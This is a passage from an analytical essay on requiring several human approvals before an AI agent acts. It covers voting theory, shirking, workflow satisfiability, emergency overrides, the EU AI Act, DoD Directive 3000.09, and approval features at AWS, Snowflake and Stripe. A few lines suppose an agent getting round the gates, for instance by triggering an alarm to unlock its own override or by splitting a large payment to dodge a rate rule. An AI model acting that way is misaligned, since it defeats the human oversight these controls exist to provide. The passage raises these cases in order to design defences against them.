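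Coughlan's other defence of unanimity relies on retrials. In his model, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury leads to a mistrial. One juror's vote can therefore matter when the others all favour conviction or all favour acquittal. Jurors can no longer infer that the defendant is probably guilty from the fact that their vote matters, so they have less reason to ignore their own evidence.

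An ordinary concurrence requirement lacks this feature, because a single refusal blocks the action. A company could add it by sending every split decision to a new panel. If it used panels of three honest officers with 80% accurate evidence and kept convening new ones until one was unanimous, false rejections would fall from 49% to 1.5%, but false approvals would rise from 0.8% to 1.5%. Each payment would need nearly six reviews on average.

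The 1999 survey argues that a mistrial system wastes information, and that a majority vote among the same average number of people would make fewer errors. This is true for juries of twelve, which would need about 175 people to reach a verdict with this evidence. It is false for the panels of three, which err less often than a majority vote of five officers (5.8%) or seven (3.3%). Retrying is efficient for small panels, but it gives a persistent attacker new people to deceive.

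Duggan and Martinelli kept the voting procedure but let the strength of each juror's evidence vary. Real approvers' evidence varies in the same way, from a vague suspicion to a signed contract with a different account number. In the model, jurors vote to convict when their evidence of guilt is above a cutoff. Under unanimity, that cutoff falls as the jury grows, so jurors with weaker evidence vote to convict.

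This result supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer more than it rebuts them. As the jury grows, the chance of error approaches zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes below 100%, but not under unanimity. In one of their examples, neither error rate under unanimity changes with the size of the jury. If evidence that a payment is bad is never stronger than four to one, and the officers require 90% confidence, that example gives a false-approval rate of 0.84% whether there are two officers or two hundred.

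But the theorem assumes a limit on how strong the evidence can be. In a simple version of this condition, no juror can become arbitrarily sure of guilt or innocence. An approver who finds a different account number in the signed contract is close to certain, and no number of approvals from people who only looked at the invoice should change that. Companies can therefore make honest refusals more likely by giving approvers access to evidence that could settle the question.

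### Experiments with mock juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* by giving groups of three or six people a decision like a jury's. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity. Only some groups could deliberate before voting.

Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Contrary to their theory, however, groups reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

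Both findings can hold because small changes in behaviour have a large effect on a unanimous verdict. Suppose six people each have evidence that is 70% accurate and regard both kinds of error as equally bad. In equilibrium, someone with evidence of innocence should vote to convict 65% of the time, and the group will convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time. If people with evidence of innocence vote to convict only 50% of the time, wrongful convictions fall to 7.5%. Mistaken votes to acquit lower the figure further, because a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

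For the groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual and group results with *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. According to the 1999 survey, McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments showed that deliberation reduces strategic voting but does not eliminate it.

A company can reasonably expect some approvers to go against their own evidence when everyone must agree. But the experiment gives no reason to expect more false approvals under unanimity than under a majority vote, at least in groups of three or six.

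### Leaving the checking to others

The jurors in these models receive their evidence without effort, but a treasury officer has to find the contract and perhaps phone the supplier. The officer may skip these checks if someone else will probably catch a bad payment.

Suppose 1% of requests are bad and an officer who inspects a bad one notices the problem 90% of the time. An officer who doesn't inspect approves the request. Each officer would dislike the release of a bad payment as much as doing 500 inspections. For an officer working alone, one inspection prevents a loss worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 500 = 4.5 inspections on average, so inspecting is clearly worthwhile.

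With n officers, an inspection helps only if none of the others catches the problem. If each of the others inspects with probability x, the benefit falls to:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9x)^(n−1)

When the benefit is above 1, an officer should inspect, and when it is below 1, the officer should rely on the others. The officers have no reason to change their behaviour when it equals 1, which gives these results if they all behave alike:

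| Officers | How often each inspects | False approval | False approval if all inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 3 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 35% | 15.3% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 17% | 18.8% | almost 0 |

Two officers do better than one, but three do slightly worse than one and ten do much worse. The exact numbers depend on the assumed costs. If the officers cared more about a bad payment, a larger panel could work well.

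The officers may also settle into a pattern where only one of them inspects. If the others know that Grace inspects everything, a second inspection would prevent a loss worth only 0.45 inspections, so they have no reason to make one. The false-approval rate is then 10% however many officers sign, and the company has no real check when Grace is away.

This incentive, too, is weaker when approvers have different jobs. A treasury officer who knows that nobody else will look at the account number can't expect another approver to catch a mistake.

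#### Redundant guards

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that adding guards to a nuclear facility can make it less secure. One reason is that guards may shirk because they assume others are watching. Another is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels well protected. A company might likewise give its agent access to larger accounts because three people sign each payment, even though only one of them checks it.

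Sagan also warns that each additional guard could be an insider who helps thieves. This applies less directly to approvers, because a corrupt approver still needs everyone else's approval, while a corrupt guard with access to the material can be dangerous alone. But a corrupt approver can block good payments and perhaps tell an outside accomplice what the others check.

#### Double-checking medicines

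Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues studied this practice at a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records.

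The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5%, the check was *primed*, meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as their own dose calculation. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Where double-checking was mandatory, the study found no significant association between double-checking and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where it was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, or the doses they chose may have differed in other ways. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

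The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. But it suggests that when a rule requires two people, often one makes the judgement and the other agrees. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020), a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the studies it compared did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

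A payment screen can prime an approver in the same way. If it shows "account verified by Frank" above the approve button, Grace starts from his conclusion. She may then look for a reason to disagree with Frank instead of finding the account number herself.

### How often people approve agents' requests

AI agents can ask for permission far more often than employees do, and people who receive many requests may begin to approve them out of habit, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests.

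That figure alone does not show that people are careless. If 1% of requests are bad, an attentive treasury officer who passes 95% of good requests and 10% of bad ones will approve about 94% of all requests. Someone who refused 7% of requests at random would have almost the same approval rate but would catch only about 7% of the bad ones. The time spent on each request is often more revealing, because nobody can compare an account number with a contract in two seconds.

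Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible when the agent edits code that they can restore, but it is too late to interrupt it once it has sent €240,000.

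Companies also have a financial reason to cut back on human review. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, while language model usage made up 20% to 25%. Pan works for a technology vendor and the figures cover one kind of agent, but he is right that banks should collect evidence of where human review catches serious problems or changes an action, and where it only adds delay.

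### Getting approvers to check for themselves

A company can prevent priming by hiding each approver's answer until everyone has answered. It can also require each approver to supply a fact instead of pressing a button. For the supplier payment, each treasury officer could find the account number in the signed contract and type it in, without seeing the number in the agent's request. The gate then compares the numbers. An officer can't complete this task by agreeing with a colleague, and has no reason to weigh a doubt against the others' approval.

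Hiding the officers' answers from one another is not enough if they still judge whether the payment should go ahead. The 1999 survey cites work by Dekel and Piccione showing that strategic voters may behave the same way whether they vote one after another or all at once. Grace can reason about what the others' approval would mean without seeing it.

Sharing the evidence is useful once everyone has recorded a first answer. Frank may know that the supplier changed banks last month, which would explain the number that worried Grace. But the company should keep the first answers and require a written explanation when someone changes a refusal to an approval. Otherwise, it can't tell whether Frank showed Grace the bank's letter or just told her the payment was urgent.

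Planted test payments give officers a personal reason to inspect. A real bad payment does no harm if a colleague stops it, so an officer can rely on the others. With a test payment, the company can record each officer's decision, so it can identify an officer who missed the test even if a colleague refused the payment. Suppose one request in fifty is a test, and missing one means as much trouble for the officer as 56 inspections, perhaps in retraining and supervised work. If inspections catch 90% of the tests, each inspection saves the officer slightly more trouble on average than it takes (0.02 × 0.9 × 56 ≈ 1.01), however many other officers there are.

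The tests have to look like real requests, or officers will learn to inspect only the tests. The gate must also block the test requests even if everyone approves them. A company that punishes missed tests but ignores unnecessary refusals will encourage officers to refuse anything unusual. It should therefore include good payments with odd features in the tests and record how often officers block them.

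Reducing the number of requests can also help if the company removes the right ones. Suppose an automatic rule releases half of all payments, such as regular bills to accounts the company has paid for years, and none of those payments are bad. The share of bad payments among the rest doubles to 2%, which makes each inspection more valuable. In the model with three officers, false approvals fall from 10.5% to 3.7%. But if attackers can make a bad payment look like a regular bill, it will reach the bank without anyone inspecting it.

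Technical limits can remove requests without requiring that bet. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The agent no longer had to ask before taking actions that could not affect anything outside the sandbox. A payment to a new supplier always affects something outside the sandbox, so it would still need approval, and the officers would have more time to review it.

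## Absent approvers, deadlock and emergency override

Officers who check every request carefully can still hold up a good payment by being away. If each approver answers before the deadline with a known probability, and their absences are independent, the chance that all of them answer in time is the product of those probabilities. At 95% each, it falls quickly:

| Approvers | All answer in time | Reliability each needs for 99% overall |
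|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 99.8% |

Independence matters less for absences than it did for errors. If each of three approvers is away 5% of the time, all three answer 85% of the time when their absences never overlap and 95% of the time when they always coincide.

An approver who answers in time may still reject a good payment. If each of three treasury officers answers in time 95% of the time and approves 95% of good payments, only 73.5% of good payments go out on time, assuming these events are independent.

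### When every step has someone but the task is still impossible

Suppose Erin asks the agent for a payment while Grace is on leave. The budget owners are Erin and Frank, and Frank is now the only available treasury officer. Erin can't approve her own request, so Frank is the only eligible approver for each role, but he can't fill both. The payment is stuck even if everyone at work wants it to go ahead.

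The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to determine whether a company can complete a task, given who may do each step and which steps must be done by the same person or by different people. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li, who also developed the algebra of approvers, studied how hard this problem is to solve.

Checking whether a valid assignment exists is easy if every step needs a different person. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that, in this case, one exists exactly when every group of steps has at least as many eligible people as steps. Erin's request fails because Frank is the only person eligible for two of its steps.

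The question gets harder when some steps need different people, others need the same person, and the rest have no such rule. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, give an example with six steps and eight employees, here numbered 1 to 8:

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| A. Create the order | 1, 2 |
| B. Approve the order | 2, 3 |
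| C. Sign for the goods | 1, 3 |
| D. Create the payment | 3, 4 |
| E. Countersign for the goods | 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| F. Approve the payment | 5, 6, 7 |

The same person must do tasks A and C. No one may do both A and B, both A and D, both C and E, or both D and F. One valid assignment gives A and C to employee 1, B to employee 2, E to employee 3, D to employee 4 and F to employee 5.

If employee 1 goes on leave, every step still has at least one eligible person, but only employee 2 can create the order and only employee 3 can sign for the goods. The same person must do both, so no valid assignment exists.

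The process can also get stuck when no one is absent. Employee 2 may create orders, but cannot sign for the goods when they arrive, perhaps weeks later. The software should therefore stop employee 2 from creating this order, even though employee 2 is on the list. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) describes how to do this. Before anyone takes a step, the software treats that person as the only one eligible for it and checks whether the remaining steps are still possible.

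### Why small workflows are manageable

Wang and Li prove that the problem is NP-hard even if the only rules require different people for certain pairs of steps, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses graph colouring, the problem of colouring points so that any two joined by a line have different colours. The points represent steps, the colours represent people, and the lines represent rules. Hard colouring problems normally have far more points than colours, but a company normally has far more employees than steps, so Wang and Li question how much the result matters in practice.

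They also analysed how the difficulty depends on the number of steps, k. With only different-person rules, a step that k or more people can do can safely be assigned last, because the other steps use up at most k − 1 of them. Only steps with fewer than k eligible people need a search, which involves at most kᵏ combinations. For six steps that is 46,656, regardless of how many employees the company has. Problems like this are *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that the running time may grow very quickly with one number, here the number of steps, but only moderately with everything else.

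Crampton, Gutin and Yeo found a method for a wider class of rules whose running time grows roughly as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of steps. They also show that the exponential growth is probably unavoidable, even with only two employees. The 2ᵏ factor is 64 for six steps and 8,192 for a 13-step loan process that Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) mention in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*.

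Karapetyan and Gutin describe a simpler method for rules that depend only on whether the same person does two steps, not on who that person is. It first groups the steps that one person will do, then matches each group to someone who can do all of them. There are 262,144 ways to assign eight people to six steps, but only 203 ways to group the steps. In the purchase order, just 15 of those groupings satisfy the rules. All 15 put A and C together, and employee 1 is the only person who can do both.

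This shortcut fails for rules about particular people, such as one that forbids two relatives from approving the same payment. Wang and Li show that with such rules the problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Even so, there are only a million ways to assign three approvers from 100 employees, and a computer can check them one by one.

The choice of software matters more for larger workflows. In *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints*, Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2018) found that a general-purpose solver failed on several tightly constrained cases, usually because it needed too much memory, while their specialised algorithm did better. Karapetyan and Gutin later got good results from general-purpose solvers by stating the problem differently. They tested computer-generated workflows, so a company would still have to test the software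 on its own workflows.

### Planning for absences

A workflow that is possible with everyone at work may fail when one person is ill. Wang and Li call a workflow *resilient* if the company can still complete it with up to t people absent, and they define three levels:

- **Static:** up to t people are absent before the work starts, and nobody else leaves. This suits a process that takes minutes.
- **Decremental:** people may also leave during the process and do not return, up to t in total. This suits a process that takes a day.
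- **Dynamic:** up to t people may be absent at each step, and they can be different people each time. This suits a process that takes several days.

The purchase order is not even statically resilient to one absence, because it cannot be completed without employee 1. Letting employee 2 also sign for goods would make it resilient to the absence of any one person.

If all the approvers must be different people, Hall's condition extends to absences. To survive t absences, every group of steps needs at least t more eligible people than it has steps. The two human roles in the supplier payment meet this condition for one absence, since each role has two eligible people and together they have three (Erin, Frank and Grace). But when Erin makes the request, the rule against self-approval removes her just as an absence would. If Grace is also on leave, the payment is stuck. To survive one real absence,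 the company has to plan for two, which means at least three eligible people for each role and at least four between them.

The level of resiliency matters when approvals take several days. Suppose Bob makes the request, so Erin can approve it. On Monday she is ill, and Frank confirms the budget. On Tuesday she is back but Grace is away, and Frank can't check the account because he has already confirmed the budget. The payment is blocked even though only one person was absent each day. Frank could check the account if Erin confirmed the budget in his place, but no one can replace a completed step in Wang and Li's model. Static resiliency is usually enough if a company collects approvals within a short window, as Schrock's draft requires.

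Checking resiliency is harder than finding one valid assignment, because the company has to find one for every possible set of absentees. Wang and Li showed that the decremental and dynamic versions are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) proved that the static version belongs to a lower class, which researchers still believe is harder than NP.

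All three versions become tractable if there are few steps and few absentees, and the rules do not depend on who the people are, as Crampton, Gutin and colleagues (2015) proved in *The bi-objective workflow satisfiability problem and workflow resiliency*. Fong objects that absentees may not be few, since 5% of a large workforce can be a lot of people. This is a fair point about a large organisation, but less so about a list of approvers. With ten eligible people and two absences, there are only 45 pairs of absentees to check.

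A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely a delay is. Crampton, Gutin and colleagues therefore give each employee a probability of being absent and look for the assignment of people to steps that is most likely to succeed. In their version of the purchase order, the best assignment that follows every rule has at least an 86% chance of completion. Letting one person create both the order and the payment raises this to at least 90%. These are lower limits; the figures are 90.3% and 93.1% if each person is independently either present throughout or absent throughout. That gain of less than three percentage points seems too small to justify breaking a rule against fraud.

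### Refusal as a bargaining position

An approver who is present may also refuse in order to get something in return. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, weighs two drawbacks of any voting rule. The first is the harm a decision can do to people whose agreement was not required. This harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because anyone who would suffer can refuse. The second is the difficulty of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity because each person can hold out for a better deal.

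Suppose five departments share a computing cluster, and an AI agent proposes changes to its settings. The following figures are invented, but they have the shape that Buchanan and Tullock describe:

| Departments that must agree | Expected harm to the others | Cost of agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | €50 | €1,050 |
| 2 | €600 | €100 | €700 |
| 3 | €350 | €200 | €550 |
| 4 | €150 | €450 | €600 |
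| 5 | €0 | €1,100 | €1,100 |

Requiring approval from three departments is cheapest. If a bad change could destroy a department's data, making the harm ten times as large, requiring all five would be cheapest, at €1,100 compared with €1,950 for four. Full concurrence therefore makes most sense for actions that could seriously harm anyone left out.

Requiring approval can prevent all harm only if everyone who could be harmed has a veto. Approvers are usually employees acting on the company's behalf, and the harm may fall on someone else. If an agent publishes a customer's records with the approval of three managers, the customer never had a chance to refuse. A fourth manager might catch a mistake, but the customer would still have no say.

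Buchanan and Yoon modelled the effect of too many vetoes in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). They showed that a resource is underused when several owners can each exclude users, to the same degree that a resource open to anyone tends to be overused.

Suppose several hospitals jointly own a medical data set, and an AI agent needs a licence from each of them for every query. The queries are worth between €0 and €100 to the agent's user, spread evenly, and cost the hospitals nothing. A single owner would earn most by charging €50, so half the queries would go ahead. With n owners who set their fees separately, each does best by charging half of what remains of the €100 after the others' fees. If they all charge the same, that gives:

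Fee per owner = €100 / (n + 1)

Share of queries that go ahead = 1 / (n + 1)

A third of the queries go ahead with two owners, but only a sixth do with five. The owners' combined income also falls, from €25 per possible query with one owner to €13.89 with five, because each owner ignores the business that the others lose when it charges its fee.

Employees can't openly charge for an approval, since that would be taking a bribe, but they can trade favours. For example, a budget owner might delay a purchase for treasury until treasury approves something else. Employees may also refuse too often without any bargaining, if they would be blamed for a bad payment but get no credit for a good one. But a company can order an employee to answer, or it can appoint another approver. It can't do either when the approver is another company that owns part of a data set.

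An automated sanctions check doesn't hold out for a better deal, although the team that controls its settings might. An AI agent that approves actions for another company is more like Buchanan and Yoon's owners, particularly if it is told to get a good price. The bargaining problem is therefore likely to be worse for approvals between organisations than within one.

### Deputies, escalation and deadlines

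Each remedy for a missing approval changes the condition for release differently. The table compares them for three treasury officers who each answer 95% of requests in time, approve 95% of good payments and approve 10% of bad ones. Any deputy, manager or override holder is equally reliable, and everyone's absences and errors are independent. The last column covers the case where an attacker stops all three officers from receiving the request.

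| Remedy | Condition for release | Good payments released | Bad payments released | Bad payments released if officers are silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry with refusal | Every officer approves before the deadline | 73.5% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Deputies | For each officer, the officer approves, or is absent and a separate deputy approves | 85.1% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Escalation | Every officer who answers approves, and one manager approves for any who don't | 85.2% | 0.11% | 9.5% |
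| Expiry with consent | No officer refuses before the deadline | 86.4% | 0.30% | 100% |
| Override | Every officer approves, or one override holder does | 97.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

*Expiry with refusal* leaves the concurrence requirement intact, and the employee can submit the payment again. It is the safest choice when waiting does little harm, but a bad one for a request to halt an agent, because the agent would keep running.

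*Deputies* recover most of the lost payments with hardly any more false approvals, because someone still checks on behalf of each absent officer. Wang and Li mention delegation as a possible way to achieve resiliency, but leave it out of their model. The deputy should act only when the officer is absent, and the agent must not be able to decide whether the officer is absent. If the agent could ask the deputy after the officer refused, each pair would approve 19% of bad payments, instead of 10% for an officer alone, assuming that both always answer. Three such pairs would approve about 0.7%, seven times as many as three officers alone.

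*Escalation* performs about as well as deputies when absences happen by chance, but much worse when an attacker causes them, because one manager then replaces all three officers. The same thing can happen when approvers have different jobs. If B is the budget owner, T the treasury officer and M a manager who can stand in for either, then:

(B ∨ M) ∧ (T ∨ M) is equivalent to (B ∧ T) ∨ M

The manager (M) can therefore replace both B and T and approve the payment alone, apart from the sanctions check. If the company lets M replace only one of them, any two of B, T and M must approve the payment.

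*Expiry with consent* turns the concurrence requirement into a no-objection rule, which suits only actions that the company can easily reverse. It releases slightly more good payments than deputies do, but three times as many bad ones.

### Emergency overrides

Sometimes refusing an action is more dangerous than allowing it. Crampton, Gutin and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system, where denying an access request during an emergency could lead to a death. Some systems therefore have a "break-the-glass" policy, named after the cover on a fire alarm, that lets someone bypass the normal rules in an emergency. Someone else typically reviews the decision afterwards.

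If one person, o, holds the override, the formal condition becomes:

Execute(a) → ((∀i ∈ R(a): Approved_i(a)) or Override_o(a))

With an override, an action goes ahead if all the required approvers agree or if one person, o, decides to release it, so no required approver has a veto any more. In the table, using the override on every blocked request lets through 9.6% of bad payments, almost as many as relying on one officer. Even if two of the three officers were excellent, it would make little difference. An attacker would also need to deceive only one person instead of three.

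An override is worse if its holder is already one of the approvers. If the budget owner (B) holds the override, the rule is (B ∧ T ∧ C) ∨ B, where C is the sanctions check and T is the third approval. That simplifies to B, so the budget owner decides every payment and the other two approvals have no effect.

The formula does not require an emergency. A company can add that condition, but it changes nothing if o also decides what counts as an emergency. Something o does not control, such as an alarm from a separate monitoring system, would have to confirm the emergency. The AI agent would also have to be unable to trigger the alarm, or it could create the conditions for its own override.

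Later review isn't in the formula either, because it happens after release. It can't undo the harm, but it can discourage a doctor from misusing the override if they would lose their job over it. An AI agent with an override may not respond to the threat of punishment. Review is therefore a better safeguard when the override holder is a person and the harm from one misuse is limited.

A narrower override keeps more of the protection. The company can require two people to use it, so that no one person can release a payment. It can also exclude some approvals from the override altogether:

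C ∧ ((B ∧ T) ∨ (O₁ ∧ O₂))

Here two override holders, O₁ and O₂, can replace the budget owner and the treasury officer, but nobody can bypass the sanctions check.

Another possibility is to break only the least important rule. Crampton, Gutin and colleagues assign a penalty to each violation and calculate the "least bad" assignment. In one illustration, the penalty for letting the same person create and approve an order is ten times the penalty for letting different people create the order and sign for the goods. With employee 1 on leave, the company could let employee 2 create the order and employee 3 sign for the goods. That breaks the rule that the same person must do both, but every rule that requires different people still holds. The company has to set the penalties before an emergency, because someone under pressure to release a payment is likely to set them too low.

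## Rules and products that require several approvals of AI actions

Some laws, policies and commercial products require more than one approval before an AI system's output takes effect or before someone changes the system. They differ in which actions trigger the requirement, who must approve, whether the approvers must be different people, what happens if an approver doesn't respond, and who can override the result.

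### Two people to confirm a face match

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with photographs of wanted people. Article 14(5), which Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight* reproduces, bars an organisation from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as those at a passport gate, because the Act does not count them as remote identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

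The two people confirm only the match. If both agree that a man on camera is on the wanted list, one officer can still decide alone whether to arrest him. The two people also make the same check, so a close lookalike in a blurred picture may well deceive both.

The word "separately" should rule out a double-check in which one nurse tells the other the answer. But recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. It also suggests that automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a record shows that two people confirmed the match, but not that the second looked at the pictures before seeing the first's answer.

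Article 14(5) sets a minimum number of confirmations without limiting how many people the organisation may ask. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, independently of the others. If the organisation asks only two people, both must confirm, so 1% of false matches get through. If it can ask up to five people and stop once two have confirmed, about 8% get through. An organisation can avoid this by treating the first refusal as final.

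The 2024 text of the EU AI Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because a second check is inconvenient. Still, a wrong match in these uses could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The rule has not taken effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in July, postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, in *Entry into Force and Application*, gives the same date.

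### Three officials to approve an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires full concurrence for some autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must then approve it before the military fields it.

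Once these officials have approved a weapon system for fielding, the directive does not require them to approve individual attacks. It requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may involve only one person. In the supplier payment example, the equivalent rule would be that three managers must approve the purchase of the agent, after which it could pay invoices without their approval.

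An approval of a system also has less definite limits than an approval of one payment. The directive requires a new review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the original approval. Changing a single character changes a digest, but someone has to judge whether a software update is substantial, which could happen often for weapons whose software changes frequently.

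Several kinds of weapon, including semi-autonomous ones, do not need the senior review. Another exemption covers systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided that an operator supervises and the targets are objects, not people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. Wrongly classifying a weapon as exempt would remove three vetoes. To guard against this, the directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that the department's procurement guidance calls for a written record of each exemption decision.

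The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The waiver covers most aspects of the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). One person can therefore replace all three approvers, and that person outranks the under secretaries among them. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole.

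The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The notice is due within 30 days and must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A deputy secretary who has to explain a waiver may be less willing to grant a doubtful one, but the notice can arrive after the military has begun using the weapon.

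A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

### Approvals at AWS, Snowflake and Stripe

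AWS, the cloud data company Snowflake and the payment company Stripe offer approval rules for individual actions. Each company runs the system that carries out the action, so it can block the action until the required approvers agree. None of the three products covers every action a customer might want to protect.

AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes a threshold rule. When someone attempts a protected operation, AWS holds it and emails an approval team. If the team has five members and the threshold is three, AWS carries out the operation as soon as the third approval arrives. AWS counts a missing answer as a rejection, and rejects the request if the session ends without enough approvals. It checks the requester's permission to perform the operation both at the start and after the team approves, so someone who loses access in the meantime can't use the approvals.

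No member of such a team has a veto. Three of the five can approve an operation even if the other two would find a serious problem with it, and possibly before those two have seen the request. It is therefore important for members to share what they find before they vote.

Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* can protect security and data settings, including network policies, administrators' roles, retention periods for old versions of data, and the settings of Snowflake's AI guardrails. If a customer protects the guardrail settings, someone who hijacks an administrator's account can't loosen the guardrails without another person's approval. Every approval policy must also protect the approval settings themselves, because otherwise one administrator could turn off the approval requirement.

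#### A threshold with vetoes

Snowflake requires two approvals by default, and customers can choose any number from one to 20. One rejection ends the request, so any listed approver can veto it until enough others have approved. Suppose the default applies and three people are listed, two of whom would approve while the third has found a problem and would reject. The third person can stop the request only by answering before both of the others have approved. If the three answer in random order, the request succeeds a third of the time.

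An administrator can remove this dependence on timing by setting the minimum equal to the number of listed approvers. Every approver must then agree, which is full concurrence. The requester should not be on the list, because if the administrator also prevents requesters from approving their own requests, the requester's approval won't count and the request can never reach the minimum.

By default, Snowflake counts a requester's own approval if the requester is on the list of approvers, so only one of two approvals may come from somebody else. If a customer lowers the minimum to one and leaves this setting on, the requester's approval alone appears to be enough, despite Snowflake's claim that no single administrator can carry out a protected action. Snowflake recommends a minimum of two to prevent this.

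Snowflake is stricter about who controls an approver's account. Automated service accounts can't be approvers. An administrator needs multi-party approval to reset an approver's password or turn off the approver's multi-factor authentication. Otherwise, the administrator could reset a colleague's password, log in as that colleague and supply the second approval.

#### Resubmitting the exact statement

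AWS and Stripe carry out an action automatically once it has enough approvals. In Snowflake, the requester must resubmit the exact same SQL statement (a database command) within three days, and Snowflake compares it with the approved request before running it. The requester therefore can't substitute a different change, but can still abandon the approved one.

The comparison covers the text of the statement, which may not contain everything that determines its effect. In Snowflake's own example, the statement activates an encryption key that the customer controls:

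```
SELECT SYSTEM$ACTIVATE_CMK_INFO();
```

The parentheses are empty, so the statement does not identify the key. The approvers have to rely on information stored elsewhere. Snowflake does not describe a check that this information stays the same between the approval and the second submission, and three days is long enough for someone to change it. A more specific statement or a second check of the stored information when the statement runs would avoid the problem.

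#### Stripe's rules for agents' keys

Stripe is the closest of the three to the supplier payment. Software sends instructions to Stripe using an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the software. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a customer can tag a key as belonging to an AI agent. Stripe then applies default approval rules to the agent's refunds, subscription cancellations, currency conversions, payouts, and outbound payments and transfers. The customer can change or delete these defaults.

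If the procurement agent tries to pay the €240,000 with a tagged key, Stripe blocks the attempt and creates an approval request. A single designated reviewer, who can't be the requester, then approves or denies it. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the company can't add a second rule to require approval from both the budget owner and the treasury officer. It would have to get one of those approvals elsewhere before the Stripe reviewer answers.

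Stripe can require approval for outbound payments only if they come from a tagged key. If an employee gives the agent an ordinary key with permission to make payments, these rules will not apply to the €240,000, so whoever issues the key in effect decides whether the payment needs an approver.

The conditions can depend on the amount, who is acting, or how many requests arrive within a certain time. A condition based on the number of requests could catch an agent that splits one payment into twenty-four smaller ones on the same afternoon. But the agent could avoid it by spreading the payments over several weeks, because it counts requests, not the total paid.

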